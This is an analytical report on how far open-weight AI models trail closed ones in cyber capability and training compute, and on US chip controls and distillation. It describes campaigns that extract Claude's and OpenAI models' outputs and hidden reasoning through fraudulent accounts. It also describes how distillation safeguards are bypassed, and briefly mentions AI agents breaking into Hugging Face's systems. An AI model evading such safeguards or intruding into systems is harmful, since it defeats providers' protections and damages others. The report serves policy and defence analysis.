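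Epoch AI's estimate, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. This estimate is a better measure of general cyber ability than Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were close, because it combines many tests and Anthropic's finding comes from one. Mythos Preview failed more than 85 per cent of the time on that test, so the result shows little about how the two models compare on easier targets.

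Still, GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than the earlier trend suggested. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026, closed models would otherwise have reached its level around November 2026. Open models, trailing by four to seven months, would then have reached it between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 came close on at least one difficult test by the end of September 2026.

Z.ai did this without training a new model from scratch. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the later stages in which a developer refines a model's skills. Z.ai says that cyber capability developed faster than it expected and that GLM-5.3, released two months after GLM-5.2, scores more than twice as high on exploitation benchmarks.

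The lag is also smaller in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In June, two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A month later, the same model scored less than a third as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench, which tests how well models can exploit flaws they are given. Similarly, Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws but is unsure how much better it is at finding them, where earlier models were already very good.

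An attacker needs both skills, while a defender can do a lot with discovery alone. Open models may therefore have nearly caught up in the skill most useful for defence while remaining months behind in the other. However, the evidence on discovery is weaker. Irregular reviewed successful runs in which GLM-5.3 had found flaws in open-source code, and concluded that code the model remembered from training had contributed to roughly 80 per cent of them. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too.

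### Preparation time, and who gets it

AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months and interprets it as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and repair flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took the call to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine offensive capabilities to benign users.

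Anthropic designed the limited release of Mythos Preview around this idea. It gave the model to selected partners for defensive use through Project Glasswing, as Chmura explained in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Participants have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI found that the counts of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

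Some of that rise may be due to spending. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability.

Most defenders were not in the programme and could buy other closed models only with the safeguards switched on. Foreign defenders were further restricted in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5. This led Anthropic to suspend the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*.

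Defenders without access to a strong closed model start preparing when the open model comes out, which is also when attackers get it. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that smaller security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, as Baptista and Chen report. Z.ai has an interest in making this argument because it publishes weights, but the argument has some support. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

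When a software maker in the programme fixes a flaw, people outside it also benefit, provided they install the update. Firefox is close to the best case because it downloads updates automatically. For the fixes that Anthropic studied, the median time between a fix becoming public and its release to users was 19 days. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes of this kind into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model may therefore be able to learn of a flaw from its fix and exploit it before the fix reaches most users.

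Organisations that update slowly are worse off. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Four to seven months is plenty of time for a browser maker with early access and automatic updates. It is probably too short for a hospital or power company that has to schedule every change to its systems, even with early access.

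A state with early access can also spend those months looking for flaws in a rival's networks. But if the rival runs the same commercial software, defensive work leaves less to attack, because each flaw an American company repairs is also closed in the rival's systems once the rival installs the update.

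## The lag in training compute

How long a closed model stays ahead, in hacking or anything else, depends partly on how much computing power its competitors have. The best open-weight models trail much further in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, than they do on benchmarks. Compute is the input that the US government tries hardest to keep from China, so the compute lag bears on whether export controls can lengthen the benchmark lag.

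### Estimating a number that developers keep secret

Outsiders have two ways to estimate training compute when a developer doesn't publish it. One starts from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion of them, and the company reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^24 for V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 for R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further.

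The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates the training compute of RoseTTAFold, an academic imitation of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure. The academics ran 64 Nvidia V100 chips for four weeks. Assuming the chips achieved 30 per cent of their peak speed, Ho gets 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of the estimate for AlphaFold 2.

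His total implies a peak of about 30 trillion operations a second per chip, which is the V100's rating for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The chip also has units for multiplying matrices, rated at about 125 trillion. If the academics used those units at the same utilisation, the total would be four times as high, and RoseTTAFold would have taken twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2 instead of half as much.

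Estimates for closed models are worse, because their developers rarely publish these numbers. Epoch AI marks each estimate as confident, likely or speculative. Most of its estimates for open models are confident or likely. Its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and it has none for o3, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. Even if analysts knew a closed model's size, they could not safely guess how much data it was trained on. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models use 20 times as much data per parameter as researchers thought optimal in 2022. Applying the 2022 ratio to such a model would underestimate its training compute by a factor of 20.

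### From a ratio to a number of months

Epoch AI's first report found that in 2024 open models trailed closed ones by roughly a year in both training compute and capability. According to TIME, the report's main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Llama was apparently also the first open model to exceed GPT-4's training compute, so the compute and capability lags were the same at GPT-4's level.

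Where only a ratio between two models is available, an assumption about growth converts it to time:

lag in months = 12 × log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gap in compute equals a lag of about 17 months (12 × log 10 / log 5). The lag is about 20 months with fourfold growth and 25 months with threefold growth.

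Ho's "speculative guesstimate" for o1's training compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the figure for R1. He assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, R1 was about 17 months behind o1 in compute, but about four months behind o1-preview on benchmarks.

The estimate for o1 could easily be wrong by a factor of three. That would put the compute lag anywhere from nine to 25 months, which is still at least twice the benchmark lag. The two lags would be equal only if o1 had used 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

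R1's capability therefore lagged much less than its compute did. DeepSeek had found efficient methods of its own, and because it started later than OpenAI, it could learn from what had already worked. Followers can also distil stronger models. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these made up for the gap in compute.

The assumed growth rate of five times a year is the weakest part of the conversion. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, the estimates imply growth of 4.3 times a year, close to the assumed rate. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 they imply only 1.6 times a year, and at that pace a tenfold gap in compute would mean a lag of nearly five years. The fivefold rate describes growth in the compute of the largest training runs, which have not always produced the best models. Comparing dates directly also gives a longer lag for R1, because GPT-4 came out 22 months earlier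 and used five times as much compute.

### The gap since R1

Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 to 2025 show only a loose relationship between training compute and capability. The ECI scores come from the same edition of the data.

| Model | Released | Access | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed, US | 21 | Likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open, China | 4.0 | Confident | 139.3 |
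| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Closed, US | 350 | Likely | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed, US | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open, US | 4.9 | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed, US | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed, China | 15 | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open, China | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 |

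Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly lower. Kimi K2 Thinking scored nearly six points higher than R1 with about the same compute, so hardly any of the progress between these two open models came from larger training runs.

Kimi was trained with about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute, a lag of almost 21 months if compute grows fivefold a year. By the scores in this table, o3 was the first closed model to reach Kimi's level, almost seven months before Kimi. Both gaps are wider than they were for R1, but the compute estimates are too rough to read much into the rise from 17 months to 21.

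In April 2026, Epoch AI's Ho found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, "though not dramatically so", as had the gap for open models. He warns that the best models in each country are not always those with the most compute, and says Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Laboratories also adopted reasoning training at different times during this period, and it improved efficiency far more than most innovations do.

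Chip shortages can't fully explain why open models are trained with so little compute. OpenAI had plenty of chips, yet it trained gpt-oss-120b with about as much compute as the Chinese developers used. A model that people will run on their own hardware has to be fairly cheap to run, which limits its size whoever makes it.

### Training runs and total computing

AI laboratories use compute to train their finished models, to run experiments that show which methods work, and to serve models to customers. According to Ho, most of the compute they pay for goes to experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), two Chinese developers, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Ho takes this as evidence that they still have to pay for research even though they copy the leaders.

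In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A gap this large affects how many ideas a laboratory can test and how many users it can serve, but the training compute of a single model measures neither.

MiniMax and Z.ai don't represent all of Chinese AI, though. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, can raise far more money. According to the investment firm Natixis, cited in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards one loan for ByteDance's data centres in South-east Asia. Ho guesses, without much confidence, that the overall compute gap between the two countries has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too.

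### What the American controls cover

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the customer. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, calls the new rule a significant shift from this position.

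BIS (2026) announced the rule in mid-November and said it was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, went further, saying in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or with a parent headquartered there. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its arithmetic. The threshold applies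 to a single data centre or to several that work as one. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies headquartered in the US. It repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a category of controls on model weights.

The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 750 of them at 40 per cent utilisation provide 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day. A Chinese laboratory could therefore repeat R1's training in about five months while staying below the threshold, but a run the size of GPT-5's would take seven years. Under the rule, laboratories can still refine existing models but effectively need a licence to train a large new one. Clifford Kurz of S&P Global Ratings estimates in Toyo Keizai's *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*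 that the threshold corresponds to about one megawatt of power and that most data centres exceed it.

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, with a deadline of 17 February 2027 according to BIS guidance reported by VOA. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mistakenly says the rule starts 90 days after the announcement.

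### How much compute is at stake

Computing power rented abroad makes up an estimated 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027, according to figures that Natixis cites. About two-thirds of this rented power is in South-east Asia. If China lost all its rented power abroad at once, it would have 77 per cent of its total left. That would set it back two months if its total grows fivefold each year. If the total only doubles each year, which may be closer to the truth for a whole country's stock of chips, the setback would be four and a half months. Either setback would be noticeable next to a lag of four to eight months but would not transform it.

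The loss would affect some laboratories more than others. Moonshot depends heavily on data centres abroad, and a source told Reuters that capacity inside China could not replace them, The Business Times reports. The Information reported that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The company has since looked harder for capacity in Europe, although the licence requirement applies there too. A national average is a poor guide to a laboratory in this position, and Moonshot makes the leading open-weight model.

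Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the restrictions have left data centres in Asia with spare capacity, which is consistent with cancelled deals like Moonshot's. It also cites Reuters in attributing the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to reduced access to chips. But Reuters' source blamed the missed November date partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and mentioned the chip rule only as a possible cause of further delay. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published, and existing providers still had most of their 90 days left. The delay is therefore weak evidence, so far, that chip controls lengthen the lag.

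It is also unclear how strictly Washington will enforce the rule, because licences are decided case by case. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, so its authority could be challenged. The House has passed a bill. President Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Xi Jinping. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that he suggested the Commerce Department might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. He was referring to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling may also continue. Tom's Hardware reports that restricted Nvidia B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

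### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Tom's Hardware compares the forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200.

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (10^15 operations a second) | 2 | 35 to 50 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2 to 22 TB/s |
| Connection to other chips | 2 TB/s | 2.6 TB/s |

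One Rubin has the peak speed of about 17 to 25 Ascends. The Ascend figure is for four-bit arithmetic, which is too coarse for much of training. At eight bits, the Ascend performs 1 × 10^15 operations a second, about half as many as the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Huawei comes much closer to Nvidia in the connections between chips, so it can partly compensate by linking many chips together, provided that China can make enough.

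Training models on these chips has been harder than running finished ones. Chinese officials urged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips for R2, its planned successor to R1, but the company could not complete a training run on them, even after Huawei sent engineers to its offices. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, which summarises the Financial Times' reporting from August 2025, lists problems with stability, software and the connections between chips. The same month, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) noted that experts still thought Chinese chipmakers were catching up fast.

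This difference limits how much the controls can restrict military use. A Chinese military that already has the weights of a good model may be able to run it on domestic chips, even if nobody in China can train the next model on those chips alone.

VOA reports that Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on training systems. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks the main uncertainty is whether such systems can run reliably for long periods. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks switching to Huawei's systems could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions in the longer run.

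### Whether scarcity makes followers efficient

Critics of export controls argue that a shortage of chips forces Chinese laboratories to use chips more efficiently. Ho partly agrees. A laboratory with little compute has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while one about to start an enormous training run may prefer methods it already trusts. He credits DeepSeek with two notable innovations: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, which trains a model to reason using less compute. A more recent example may be GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in November 2026 while GLM-5.5 was late. Z.ai claims that a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model perform like one with two to three trillion parameters.

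Efficiency gains shrink the lag only if they help followers more than leaders. If both sides need half as much compute, a tenfold gap is still tenfold. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American laboratories can adopt them. Some innovations, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, also save more compute in larger training runs. Ho observes that the transformer, reasoning models and the laws that predict how models improve with scale all came from Google or OpenAI, which had ample compute to test ideas. He concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though he doesn't rule it out.

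The shortage of chips has probably made Chinese laboratories more efficient, but that doesn't mean the controls helped them. With more chips, the same researchers could have run more experiments and trained larger models.

### The next two or three years

In April 2026 Epoch AI's Ho thought the gap between the United States and China was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years. American companies were building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic production held Chinese companies back. He quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap might be widening. Ho was much less sure about what would happen after three years, because that depends on future export rules, smuggling and renting, how much Beijing decides to spend, and Chinese chip production. Chinese production is more likely to catch up the further ahead one looks.

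He made this forecast seven months before the rule on remote access, and he counted renting compute among the ways Chinese laboratories might keep up. If the United States enforces the rule, the gap in compute is more likely to widen than it was in April. The gap in capability would probably widen too, but judging by R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it would be smaller than the gap in compute.

Ho adds that the capability gap could widen even if the ratio of compute stayed the same, because companies with more chips can use their models to speed up their own research, a point Anthropic also makes. In April he judged this benefit perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

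## Copying, distillation and theft

DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, yet R1 was only about four months behind o1-preview on benchmarks. A follower can make up for a shortage of compute by inventing more efficient methods, copying methods that worked for others, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. The last of these most clearly helps followers more than leaders. A state that stole a leader's weights would not have to use any of these methods.

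### Inventing better methods

DeepSeek's two best-known inventions save compute in different ways. One, multi-head latent attention (MLA), compresses the data a language model stores while it writes. The model stores a set of numbers for every token so far, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. On long texts these numbers can fill a chip's memory, so compressing them lets the same chips handle more text at once.

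GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An older method trains a second model to predict how well each attempt should go, which takes a lot of extra compute. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

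advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

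DeepSeek published both methods, so the leaders can use them too. To gain on the leaders this way, a follower would have to keep inventing faster than they do, which is hard when they can outbid it for researchers. Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

Chinese laboratories may get more for their money, though. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand discuss why Chinese models have kept up better than Lambert expected. He suspects that their makers need less capital to build good models, perhaps because salaries are lower or because catching up costs less than pushing the frontier, but he doesn't claim to know the cause.

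### Copying what has worked

A follower can skip a lot of research by learning which ideas worked. Leaders publish some of them, and researchers talk to one another and change employers. Even from a release with no technical details, competitors learn that a result is possible and worth reproducing. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because several runners broke four minutes soon after the first one did. The academics who imitated AlphaFold 2 came close to reproducing it within seven months, although they had little public information to work from.

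Several laboratories likewise released reasoning models within months of o1-preview, sometimes using several times less compute. But they had a head start, because SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI's earlier research and its hiring of Noam Brown, a specialist in game-playing AI, had already pointed towards reasoning models, and that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing on related methods. Copying an unexpected breakthrough would therefore probably take longer than the 130 days between o1-preview and R1.

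A follower that fully understood a new model on release day would still have to train its own. If training takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, and the leaders keep up their recent pace of one model every 51 days, they will have released one or two more by the time the follower finishes. Copying ideas can't bring the lag much below three months unless the follower already has a suitable base model and only needs to refine it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

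Leaders can also copy followers, by reading their papers, examining their open models and hiring their staff. Leaders have less to learn, so copying probably favours followers somewhat, but Ho doubts that it could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation favours followers because a stronger model usually has more to teach a weaker one than the reverse. The developer collects a large number of prompts, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It records the answers and, where it can get it, the reasoning behind them. After discarding wrong or badly written answers, it trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest one token at a time. For each token in the teacher's text, the training program calculates:

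loss = −ln(probability the student gave to that token)

It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. The loss is 2.3 if the student gave the token a probability of 10 per cent, and 0.7 if it gave 50 per cent. With enough examples, the student learns to write much like the teacher. Developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning.

Training a model on another model's reasoning can improve it far more than training it on answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a small Llama model of 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model scored under 1 per cent at first and 3 per cent after training on questions and answers alone. After training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it scored 52 to 55 per cent. The benefit was much smaller on MATH, a harder test, where training on reasoning raised the score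 from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and the results show how much of R1's ability a smaller student model can retain. The compute figures below are rough estimates for the student models. They assume six operations per parameter per token and 18 trillion training tokens for each base model, the figure SemiAnalysis gives for the 72-billion-parameter version.

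| Model | Active parameters | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 4.0 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 3.5 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 1.5 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 0.8 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 0.2 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

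Training the largest student took almost as much compute as training R1, and nearly all of it went into the Qwen base model. The 7-billion-parameter student took about a fifth as much. It scored 95 per cent as high as R1 on MATH but only 69 per cent as high on GPQA Diamond.

Epoch AI's Ho infers from these results that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude. Because the two estimates differ so much, he is wary of relying on either. He guesses from broader evidence, such as how OpenAI's small "mini" models compare with the full versions, that distillation can cut compute several-fold overall, though probably not tenfold. He also warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse on other tasks.

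The fine-tuning takes very little compute. Ho says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about one five-thousandth of R1's training compute. A data centre just below the licensing threshold in November's chip rule could do it in about 45 minutes. Chip controls therefore hardly affect this step, although they affect training of the base model and what comes after fine-tuning.

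The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the student improves by trial and error. Lambert and Brand think most of a leading model's strongest abilities come from this stage, where a teacher is less help. The student has to make its own attempts, and a big training run involves tens of millions of them. Paying Claude or GPT to grade every attempt would be very slow and expensive. A follower still needs its own chips, practice problems and engineers for this stage.

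### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot.

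The companies' shares of the exchanges don't match their success. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths, yet Moonshot and Z.ai made the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader for reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the total, could cover only a tiny part of a large run. However, Anthropic sees only its own traffic, and a few well-chosen exchanges may be more useful than millions of routine ones.

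The US government made a stronger claim in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, says distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it. Some of the advisory's details are questionable. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The models it lists for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away. It also says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so that data could have affected only the last stages of training.

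OpenAI followed at the end of September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. Moonshot had announced K3 by then. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

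Tom's Hardware also describes an Anthropic report that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. If so, tests run through Moonshot's service, unlike tests of downloaded weights, could partly have measured Claude.

Moonshot denied in July that K3 was the product of distillation. When US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators that month, the regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. China's Commerce Ministry later accused the United States of extensively distilling Chinese models, as Kobie (2026) reports in *What is AI distillation?*. In at least one reported case, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's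 Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Chinese developers have almost certainly trained on American models' outputs on a large scale. The evidence goes beyond accusations, since some of the more than 300 Chinese documents Reuters reviewed describe the practice openly. In November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported turning about 5,000 selected o1 answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

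### How much of the lag distillation removes

No good public measurement isolates distillation's effect on the lag. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A proper test would train two copies of the same base model identically, except that one would learn from the latest Claude and the other from an older open-weight model. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a result, because a laboratory would have to reveal how it got the data. The strongest model also may not be the best teacher. Lambert says that many people have tried replacing old teachers with new ones, but that the best open dataset for this kind of training still relies on QwQ-32B, an early reasoning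 model.

Rough estimates of how much time distillation saves vary widely. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, cutting the compute needed by a factor of three to five saves about eight to 12 months. ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese laboratories gain by following the Americans closely implies about seven months, with distillation providing only part of that. Lambert suggests that distillation saves a follower a few months in a specific domain. A few months is the most plausible of these figures. If distillation did much more, any developer could catch up with Kimi or GLM by training on their freely available outputs, but few have.

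Kimi K3 is some evidence for the opposite view. It came close to American models on general tests but fell far behind in exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on Claude's answers, which would contain few advanced attacks because Anthropic's safeguards block them. That would explain the gap, but so would the unusually large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made that April, which would have left any follower behind. A month after K3, GLM-5.3 did far better at exploitation. Anthropic says Z.ai extracted cyber skills from American models to build it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

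### The defences of autumn 2026

The leading laboratories now focus on protecting their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The company limits how reasoning can move between accounts, uses a classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans or charges persistent offenders. It puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

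In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

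All these figures come from the companies. The number of tokens a follower can still collect matters more than the percentage blocked. Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90 per cent cut would leave 10 billion, more than double what he says is enough to distil R1. A 99 per cent cut would leave one billion, which would hinder the follower much more.

Reinforcement learning may also make up for poorer data. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually test defences straight after fine-tuning, whereas a real copier would keep training. They found that once reinforcement learning was added, data that was easy to get from existing services improved reasoning as much as full hidden reasoning did. They did not test the autumn defences, which came out after the paper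 was published.

An internal OpenAI study partly supports them. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on either a teacher model's exact reasoning or what ordinary users see, including summaries of that reasoning. After fine-tuning, the copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cyber tests. After reinforcement learning, they kept that advantage only when they could use the largest amount of compute tested for answering, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Hiding the reasoning therefore helps, but perhaps less than the fall in successful attacks suggests.

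The US agencies recommend that providers go further than blocking suspected distillers. Providers could subtly alter the answers they give them or quietly switch them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing why. Followers can also buy logs of other people's conversations with American models, a trade that Tom's Hardware describes as hard to stop.

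New Chinese models in 2027 might show whether the defences work. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to separate the effect of the defences from that of the US restrictions on remote access to chips, which came five weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

### Stolen weights

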